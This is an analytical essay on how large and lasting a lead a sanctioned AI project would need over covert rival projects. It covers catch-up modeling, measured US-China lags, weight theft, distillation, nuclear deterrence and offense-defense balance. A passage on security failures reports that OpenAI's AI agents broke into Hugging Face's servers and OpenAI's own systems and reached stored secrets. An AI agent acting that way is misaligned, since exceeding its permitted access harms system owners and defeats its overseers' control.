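The authors treat their estimate as provisional. The day after they released the scenario, they wrote that many of them had had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it and that they still had substantial uncertainty. They also thought further work could greatly improve the analysis. The scenario's text has changed since then, and Hamamoto found corrections as late as 23 September 2026.

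They do stress the starting date. In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can take over programming at the leading companies, and one author thought covert projects looked manageable in that case. Covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after that point. They would then start with an AI that could already do much of their research, so they would need fewer human experts and fewer discoveries of their own.

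The agreement might well come too late by this standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that there was about a 50 percent chance of AI automating all AI research by the end of 2028, according to Hamamoto. In the scenario, the two countries don't start counting chips until 2029.

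## How quickly does a lead shrink?

*AI 2040*'s estimate of more than a decade mostly reflects how slowly a covert project would work with so few chips. But a follower also gains from the leader's work, and gains fastest when it is far behind. Gan models both kinds of progress, and in his model, how long a lead lasts depends largely on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

### When the leader stops

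Each month, the follower's own research adds an amount a to its capability, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap G. If the leader stops advancing, the gap shrinks by a + δG per month.

To find when the gap reaches zero, note that a + δG equals δ × (G + a/δ). The quantity G + a/δ thus loses a share δ of itself each month, which is exponential decay. It starts at G₀ + a/δ, where G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and it has fallen to a/δ when the follower draws level. The time this takes, T*, satisfies

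e^(−δT*) = (a/δ) / (G₀ + a/δ) = 1 / (1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

and taking logarithms gives Gan's formula for the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace until then was moving at a + δG₀ a month, so its calendar lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves only u:

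T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio of catch-up time to lag is close to 1 if the follower relies on its own research, and it rises as diffusion matters more. In Gan's main case, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, so the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. The full version of the model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives a similar figure of 81 percent.

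The six-month lag is the midpoint of a four-to-eight-month range that Gan attributes to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post on slowing down American companies. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lag implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent. The inferred share therefore depends heavily on the lag, which is uncertain.

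Still, the difference between the two measures matters for policy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as writing that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead allows. If people measure that lead as a calendar lag, they may underestimate how long the leader could stop. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal.

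### When the leader only slows down

A sanctioned project working under a ceiling might slow down without stopping. Suppose it advances by ν a month. The gap then changes by ν − a − δG a month and moves toward the level

G* = (ν − a) / δ

If ν is smaller than a, this level is negative, so the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader finishes first. If ν is at least a, the follower never passes the leader.

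In the earlier example, a follower 60 points behind gains 2 points a month from its own research and closes about 13 percent of the gap through diffusion.

| Leader's speed (points a month) | Gap | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stays at 60 | Stays at 12 months |
| 4 | Shrinks toward 15 | Falls toward 5 months |
| 2 | Shrinks toward 0 without reaching it | Falls toward 0 |
| 1 | Reaches 0 after about 16 months | The follower is ahead |

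A leader can therefore stay ahead as long as the agreement lasts and still end up with a lead too small to be useful. That would satisfy the second premise of the argument from a lead but not the third.

In Gan's main case, the leader needs little research to stay ahead, because the follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's at full speed. Under the square-root rule, which Gan also assumes, the leader can match the follower's speed by using less than 1 percent of its compute for research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. If it uses 0.85 percent, it just stays in front until it reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but this takes 47 months instead of 18, and the follower is almost level by then.

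### Why catch-up time falls during a pause

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower needs less time to close it as its compute grows. Gan assumes that companies keep installing chips during the pause, so compute doubles every six months. Under the square-root rule, the follower's research capacity then doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement after a year can therefore do its own research twice as fast as it could on the first day.

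The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls by less than half each year because, in the model, more chips do not speed up diffusion.

Inspectors would have to get faster as the pause went on. Taking ten months to find a secret advance would be soon enough if the advance began on the first day of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors found it.

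Gan also varies how much the follower depends on the leader. Every follower in this table is six months behind when the pause begins:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
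| None | 100% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the follower has as much compute as the leader. It needs 4.4 months rather than six because it now has more chips than the leader had when the leader made the same progress. The gap and the lag are the same in every row, so they aren't enough to determine how much time the leader has.

### What changes if the project is covert

Gan says his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what any country can do. The follower in his scenario operates openly, and its compute grows as fast as the leader's. Its own research is already weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The covert project in *AI 2040* would be weaker still, with about 0.5 percent of the compute that lawful projects use for research, and it would struggle to get new chips.

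For a follower that learns nothing from the leader, Gan gives the catch-up time as

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

where L is the follower's lag, d is how many months of the pause have passed, κ is its research capacity compared with the leader's, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity. Under the square-root rule, a project with 1/200 of the leader's research compute has a κ of about 0.07. The first row of the next table uses this formula. The other two rows come from the same model but hold the number of hidden chips fixed, which Gan does not do. All three start with a six-month lag.

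| Covert project with 1/200 of the leader's research compute | Starts at once | Starts after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No diffusion, chips grow as fast as the leader's | 28 months | 12 months |
| No diffusion, no new chips | 72 months | 72 months |
| Diffusion as in Gan's main case, no new chips | 20 months | 20 months |

If inspectors can keep new chips away from a covert project, waiting no longer shortens the time it needs to catch up. But this protection depends on the supply chain staying tightly controlled for the whole pause.

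Diffusion makes an even larger difference. With the same few chips, the project needs six years if it learns nothing from the leader and less than two if it learns as easily as Gan's open rival. The second figure is probably too low, because in the model a follower absorbs what it learns without using any compute, while a real project needs chips to test a new method and train an AI with it. The six-year figure is probably too high under any regime that publishes its research, as Plan A would.

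### Stolen models

Capabilities spread gradually in Gan's model, but a covert project that steals the weights of the leader's best AI system closes the gap immediately, however long catching up would otherwise have taken. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the system.

After a theft, a leader that had paused would not regain its lead, but one advancing at full speed would be almost three months ahead again after three months, at least until the next theft. This is because a thief with 1/200 of the leader's research compute would work at about 1/14 of the leader's speed, even with the same AI to help. The stolen AI would still make the thief's research faster than before. In Gan's calibration, the same compute brings ten times as much progress with AI that surpasses human scientists as with AI that has just automated machine-learning engineering.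 A theft late in the sanctioned project's work would therefore do much more harm than an early one.

As of late 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since a thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

Some lesser security failures at the leading companies have become public. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of them about an unreleased model, but no model weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). That summer, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (usually things like passwords and access keys), according to International Business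 Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Neither case shows that an outsider could have copied a frontier model, but they give little reason to think a state's hackers could not.

### Copying by asking questions

A follower can also imitate a better model without stealing it, by training its own model on the better one's answers. This is called distillation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models using thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. Imitation may also get cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI product that could have made the company's models less expensive to imitate.

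We don't know how much distillation contributes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, came close enough to the American frontier to alarm officials in Washington. The Transformer article *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of K3's ability came from imitation and how much from its developers' own ideas. This is the division between δ and a in Gan's model, so outsiders can't yet check his figure of 81 percent.

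Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures. Gan's results suggest a smaller gain, though he measures catch-up time rather than the size of the lead. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

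A covert project could distill a sanctioned project's models if it could pass as an ordinary customer. It could copy only what appears in the models' answers, and only from models that outsiders are allowed to use. A sanctioned project could therefore protect its lead by keeping its best systems to itself, but Plan A would offer them to the whole world.

### Lags measured in 2026

The best available measurements compare Chinese models with American ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

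The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the center may have a political agenda and notes that an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap.

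Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, found that the lag was shrinking. In July, it judged that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The tests measured hacking skill, such as finding security flaws and carrying out longer attacks, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, so the results may not apply to AI research.

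In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures. Nine months would be slightly more than the American center's eight and clearly more than the four to seven that the British institute found.

Some reports give the gap as a difference in scores, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. That figure could still be consistent with a lag of several months. If the best score rises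 by half a percent a month, a 3 percent gap is six months of progress.

Four to nine months is a fair range for how far the best public Chinese models lag in 2026, though the low end comes from hacking tests alone. Gan's six-month figure falls within that range. None of these tests measures how long catching up would take, because no leader has stopped advancing.

### Why these lags say little about covert projects

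Chinese companies have kept up, but they have had far more hardware than a covert project would. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the covert project in *AI 2040* would have 0.25 percent. Much of China's hardware is foreign. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese developers trained more than 90 percent of their notable language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips. According to Transformer, an American official told reporters that Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on smuggled Nvidia chips or on Nvidia chips in Thailand that it used remotely. A covert project could hardly rent a foreign data center without creating records that inspectors look for.

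Even companies that operate openly struggle to get enough advanced chips. Transformer reports leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Qian also regards advanced chips as the main limit on Chinese AI and thinks that the country's abundant electricity cannot make up for the lack of them. This suggests that a covert project would fall further behind than today's Chinese companies.

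But today's lags could also make a covert project look weaker than it is. Researchers can test only the models that companies release or let them examine. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good systems that it keeps private. American companies have unreleased models too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. The problem is worse for a covert project, because its developers would release nothing to test.

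## How large must a lead be to neutralize a rival?

In 2026, the best public Chinese models are about four to nine months behind American ones. Whether a lead of that size could neutralize a rival depends on how fast AI is improving, because a developer gets much more done in six months when AI does most of the research.

### The same lag at different times

Gan models a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1, with 15 months for the first half and three for the second. Its capability grows by about 0.01 a month at the beginning and 0.35 a month at the end.

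Progress speeds up because better AI makes the same compute ten times as productive by the end, and the growing stock of chips speeds up research by almost another factor of three. The next table uses Gan's equations to calculate what a constant six-month lag amounts to at different points along the way.

| Month of the takeoff | Leader's capability | Gap to a follower six months behind | Research speed with the leader's AI, compared with the follower's |
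|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.6 times |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| 18 | 1 | 0.71 | 5.1 times |

The last column compares the two AIs on equal numbers of chips. By the end, even a one-month lag produces a gap of 0.25, four times the gap that a six-month lag produced at the start.

A slower takeoff doesn't change this pattern much. In Gan's 36-month case, the six-month lag still grows from about 0.02 of the scale to 0.60. But the pattern depends on his assumption that progress accelerates. If progress were steady, a six-month lag would remain a third of an 18-month scale throughout. Forecasts of how long this stretch will take also vary widely. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

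A pause also changes how much progress a month's lead represents. Suppose that in a contest between two equal countries, the progress a leader makes in its first 12 months at full speed would be decisive. If both countries pause but keep installing chips, one that cheats after a year of the pause can make the same progress in 7.0 months, and one that cheats after two years can make it in 3.9. Negotiators who had set the danger threshold at a 12-month lead would have to keep lowering it as the pause went on.

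Gan's scale measures how useful an AI is for research. Nobody knows how much a gap of 0.7 would help in finding a hidden data center or stopping a missile.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom argues that a fast transition to superintelligence favors a single winner, and his argument depends on how long the transition takes compared with the lag between projects. A lead of a few months is enough if the transition takes days but matters little if the transition takes decades. If it takes months or years, the outcome could go either way. According to a reader's summary of his chapter on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2020), a project that reaches strong superintelligence months before anyone else might have enough time to deal with its potential rivals and form a singleton.

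Gan's 18 months fall in the middle range, where the outcome is uncertain. When the leader finishes its takeoff, a follower six months behind has started its own but covered less than a third of the scale.

The kind of acceleration also matters. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or runs the whole business of making chips. They expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, because it needs no new factories, and one that includes chip production to spread power across more countries and industries.

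A software explosion would probably give the sanctioned project its largest lead in AI, but at that point the project would have little new equipment to use against a rival. This weakens the argument that a large lead would make covert rival projects harmless.

### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

A leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody, simply by growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes its own conclusions as tentative, examines this possibility. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating. In the simplest version of the argument, output follows

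Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster.

Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and the other has 40, and they start by growing at 6 and 4 percent a year, with each bloc's growth rate rising in proportion to its output. The larger bloc has 69 percent of world output after ten years, 86 percent after 15, and 98 percent 18 months later. Real growth would hit limits that this calculation leaves out, but a modest initial advantage could still become overwhelming late and suddenly.

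One objection Forethought considers is that a country with less than half of world output could not outgrow the others if they traded among themselves. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Another objection is that cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs, but a country that expected to double its output every year might accept a temporary loss.

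Diffusion is a more serious problem because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping German factories build robots, for example, and those robots would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

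A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that diffusion would slow down by itself because once AIs do the research, no human employees will know the secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought that even a small country could then outgrow the world with a large enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe"), but only if other countries don't attack it or cut off its trade.

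A related objection is that a leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a superintelligence could do so. He acknowledged that no country had done this in the industrial revolution, when several leading powers always held one another in check.

Outgrowing a rival would be hardest under an agreement like Plan A, because a country that secretly cheated would still get the sanctioned project's systems. Its economy would grow along with everyone else's, and only its covert AI would be behind. Members could expel the country, but only if they detected the cheating.

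### From the laboratory to the field

A better AI does not immediately give its owner better weapons or defences. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, discusses this delay. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. Somebody still has to build the factories, and the armed forces then have to reorganise and train. Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can settle the thousands of decisions people disagree about along the way. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, assumes that economies and militaries will take more than a few years to integrate AI that outperforms people at a broad range of important tasks.

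The leader therefore has enough time only if

time to find the project + time to build what is needed + time to act < time until the covert AI is dangerous

and a lag in months appears nowhere in this condition. In Gan's full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time falls to 9.9 months at its lowest, so the leader has about ten months between reaching the top of the scale and seeing its rival arrive there. By Mueller's assumption, that is too short to equip an army.

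A covert project with few chips would give the leader more time. Suppose the project is six months behind when the leader reaches the top of the scale, has 1/200 of the leader's research compute, and gets no new chips. By Gan's equations, it would need about six years to reach the same level if it learns nothing from the leader, but only about 16 months if it learns as easily as the open follower in his main case. A leader that needed six months to find the project, two years to build the necessary tools and two months to act would succeed in the first case and fail in the second. The covert AI might also become dangerous well before it reached the top of the scale, which would shorten both periods.

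The long delays apply mainly to new weapons and to anything that large organisations have to adopt. Some other tools, such as cyberattacks, take much less time to build because they need no factory. A leader could also prepare defences before its AI reached the top of the scale.

### Hidden nuclear weapons

Fearon mainly argues that even a very large lead in AI would not let a country safely overpower a nuclear-armed rival. The country would have to either destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

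For the first, the leader would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The rival could also use decoys, or keep missile submarines in large lakes where anti-submarine forces can't reach them. A cyberattack on the command system might work for a while, but the weapons would still exist, and armed forces can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks.

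He thinks a perfect missile defence would be no easier. Even if the leader had one, a rival could smuggle small bombs into its cities or plant them on the seabed.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little general superiority helps. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and the United States has thousands more warheads. Yet nobody can safely invade North Korea, and its government has not given up its nuclear weapons in the face of American superiority. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He says conflict with nuclear weapons is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

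Fearon allows some exceptions. Deterrence would fail if an AI could control people's minds, including those of the officers in charge of the missiles. An AI that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own side's might also give a large advantage in conventional war, at least briefly. People who expect superintelligence to arrive very fast may think he underestimates it. He replies that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we let ourselves imagine any power that physics permits, and that nobody should race to build an AI that powerful anyway, because no government could be trusted with it.

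His argument is convincing about conquest, but neutralizing a covert project requires much less. The leader only has to stop work at certain data centers, not occupy the country or destroy its arsenal. The other government then has to decide whether to risk nuclear war over those data centers. In Fearon's terms, the outcome depends on how much each side cares about the project. A government might be more willing to lose a covert AI it saw as a useful extra than one it saw as its only protection against domination. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have much less to threaten the leader with.

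### When the leader's success does not end the danger

Gan assumes either that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other or that it does not. How much this choice matters depends on what the two countries do beforehand. The next table compares his figures for the chance of a global catastrophe under the 24-month mutual pause and in three other cases.

| What the two countries do | The first to finish ends both dangers | The second country continues to the end |
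|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, follower races | 29% | 94% |
| Leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety, follower races | 41% | 86% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The risk levels are illustrative, and the differences between them matter more. In a race, neutralizing the rival reduces the risk by 19 points. After the mutual pause, neutralizing the rival reduces it by 72 points, because the leader's own AI is quite safe and almost all the remaining danger comes from the other country. An agreement's success therefore depends more on what happens to the last project outside it as the agreement works better for those who comply.

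The two assumptions about the rival are extremes, since a real leader would need some time to act. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the risk of full-speed development falls in the second half of the scale. By his equations, the follower in the race is about a third of the way up the scale when the leader finishes, and it passes the halfway point about two months later. If the follower's risk is distributed the same way, a leader that needs ten months to intervene prevents almost none of it, and even a leader that needs three months acts only after the follower has entered the riskier second half.

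Making the follower's AI safer would help even if nobody could stop its project. When the leader pauses for 12 months and the follower races to the end, the 94 percent falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does. It falls to 47 percent if the follower learns at half that speed but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader doesn't need a decisive advantage for this, but the follower has to use the safety work it receives.

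A leader can also lose its lead and still finish first. In Gan's scenario of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheats from the first day catches up after 12 months. But when the leader restarts, it has 64 times as much compute as at the beginning, which makes its research eight times as fast under the square-root rule. It therefore covers the whole scale in 3.6 months instead of 18.

But by Gan's equations, the follower has the most capable AI in the world for about 26 months, and could use it to attack the leader's data centers, for instance. The follower is about a fifth of the way up the scale when the leader restarts, and the leader needs almost two more months to pass it.

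### Plans that build on a lead

Several prominent writers want the United States and its allies to gain this sort of superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will provide a decisive economic and military advantage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

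*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, contains the most direct proposal for using a lead against rival projects. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and researchers at leading AI companies. They propose that a national project should aim to develop "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise relations between the great powers. The published version omits the description of these capabilities, but from the rest of the text they seem to be tools for delaying or disrupting Chinese AI development.

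Harris and Harris say that the United States must keep a "substantial lead" but don't say how large. They want the project to slow its rivals with the narrowest tools that would work, since a broad superintelligence may be impossible to control and an unpredictable tool would be useless. A project with such tools might not need to build superintelligence at all. They also insist that America has no real lead until its companies can stop China from stealing their work.

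The military and intelligence operators Harris and Harris interviewed said that nobody knows whether a capability is real until they have used it against an adversary. Harris and Harris therefore want offensive operations to begin at the start of the project. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but argue that developing superintelligence will provoke rivals anyway. Such operations are a practical answer to Fearon's point about rehearsals, but only on a small scale, because a government can learn from many minor acts of disruption but gets only one attempt at disarming a nuclear power.

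*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main reason not to race is that racing could provoke rivals to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI can give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improves military power too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also undermines nuclear deterrence. But if other governments believe that both conditions hold, they have good reason to attack the leader's data centers or chip factories before the project succeeds. They might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike in the hope of avoiding a nuclear response.

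Katzke and Futerman deliberately adopt the assumptions of people who favor a race and don't defend them. Fearon thinks rivals should doubt that the leading state could disarm them, and if they did, Katzke and Futerman's argument would be much weaker. But Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, true or not. A lead too small to neutralize a nuclear power could still frighten it into attacking.

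### What each route requires

The table is the author's synthesis of the evidence above and the four ways to use a lead. No source gives thresholds for these uses. The entries describe a state-backed covert project with far less compute than the sanctioned project.

| Route | Size of lead | Duration of lead | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the project | Possibly modest. The AI must interpret evidence better than human inspectors, and better than the covert project can disguise it. | As long as the agreement lasts, with each discovery early enough to leave time for a response. | The project leaves too few traces, or inspectors can't get the data. |
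| Outcompete it | Very large in the economy and the armed forces as well as in AI. | Probably years, until factories and organisations have caught up with the AI. | The technology spreads, or the covert AI is dangerous even though it is inferior. |
| Disable it | Large in the particular skills needed. It must be decisive only if the leader also has to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. | Long enough to find the project, prepare and act before its AI is dangerous, and to do so again if it is rebuilt. | Nobody knows where it is, or its government is willing to risk a war over it. |
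| Defend against what it builds | Large enough to foresee the main threats and develop countermeasures. Where attack is much easier than defence, no lead may be enough. | Long enough to produce and distribute the defences before an attack, and then to keep them up to date. | The attack is of a kind that nobody prepared for, or comes before the defences are in place. |

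## Which dangers remain however large the lead is?

A covert project that can help somebody make a pathogen is dangerous however far behind it is. This danger depends on the project's absolute capability, so a better AI elsewhere doesn't prevent it. A project that is far behind can't win a war against the leader or dominate its economy, because those dangers depend on how its capabilities, including its weapons, compare with the leader's.

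A lead protects directly against relative dangers, but it helps against absolute dangers only if the leader uses it to build and deploy a defence in time. An AI that escapes control is a mixed case, because the damage it does depends partly on others' ability to stop it.

Plan A addresses both relative and absolute dangers without relying on a lead. Astral Codex Ten illustrates a relative danger with an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown ninefold relative to China's and could crush it. An absolute danger is that somebody could turn technology meant for curing cancer into a biological weapon. The plan would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, but a covert project would be outside those zones.

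### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a leader should usually have some time to prepare. As chips and algorithms improve, each dollar spent on training buys better performance. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a developer with the same budget can train a better model (the performance effect).

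In one hypothetical case, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. The large investor is the first to reach some dangerous capability. The company and eventually the individual reach it too, but by then the large investor has much better models. In practice, the largest investors have also increased their spending fastest and kept their best algorithms to themselves, which widens the gap.

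Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will probably be the first to encounter most dangerous capabilities. They could then warn governments and use their better models to build defences before the capability spreads. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before it spreads an adaptation buffer, and thinks that using this time well is more realistic than trying to stop the spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also urge governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

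The leader stays ahead only if its own performance keeps rising, and on some tasks there is little left to gain. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Pilz and colleagues point out that smaller developers can catch up when the leader nears such a ceiling. An international agreement that capped AI capabilities would have the same effect, because the sanctioned project could not improve while the capped level kept getting cheaper for a covert project to reach. The sanctioned project would still have far more chips, so it could run many more copies of its AI for defence.

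Some dangerous models may also need very little compute. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 needed. A single H100 chip running at 10^15 operations a second could do that many in little more than a day. Pilz and colleagues worry that tools like AlphaFold could help people design biological weapons. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for training runs above 10^22 operations, a hundred times what AlphaFold took. A lead in general-purpose AI therefore doesn't guarantee that the sanctioned project will be the first to build a dangerous specialised tool.

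The leader may also fail to notice what its own model can do until outsiders are using it, and someone who steals the model can leave the leader no time to prepare. The lead is smallest against states, which can afford to train better models than individuals can. The leader therefore has good reason to expect some warning, but can't count on it being enough.

### When more capability helps the defender

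The offense–defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In their models, as both sides invest more, the increases first help the attacker and then help the defender. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go around the half wall.

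Their cyberattack model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side's discoveries are random and independent. The number the attacker can expect to have to itself is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws.

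| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker finds a fifth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 90 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools give the attacker more to use. Once the defender finds most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. A fivefold advantage for the defender cuts the number of zero days to a fifth, but the number reaches zero only if the defender finds every flaw. So even here, complete safety depends on how good the defender's AI is in absolute terms.

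Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully protecting a weak point must stop attacks there. The defender must eventually be able to protect every weak point. Until then, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps. And the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point.

They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because a huge number of interceptors would get in one another's way. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. If both sides build ten times as many, the ship is in more danger than before, because 25 missiles out of 100 get through instead of two or three out of ten.

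### Fixing software before the attack

A leader has a good chance of defending against cyberattacks. Its AI can look for software flaws before a covert project's weaker AI finds them, and developers can release a fix without manufacturing anything. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. A covert project that had copied the leader's AI would probably find many flaws that the leader had already fixed.

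But their simple model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, whereas companies write new software all the time. The leader would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. It would also have to keep its tools from the covert project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools that detect flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of the AI arms race in cybersecurity, raises another problem. In the model, an attacker gains more from each extra unit of AI investment when the defender has invested more, because the attacker's AI works partly by eroding defences. A defender whose extra units initially achieve more than the attacker's can therefore lose that advantage as it invests. This comparison covers only the next unit of investment, so it doesn't mean that the defender would have been safer spending less.

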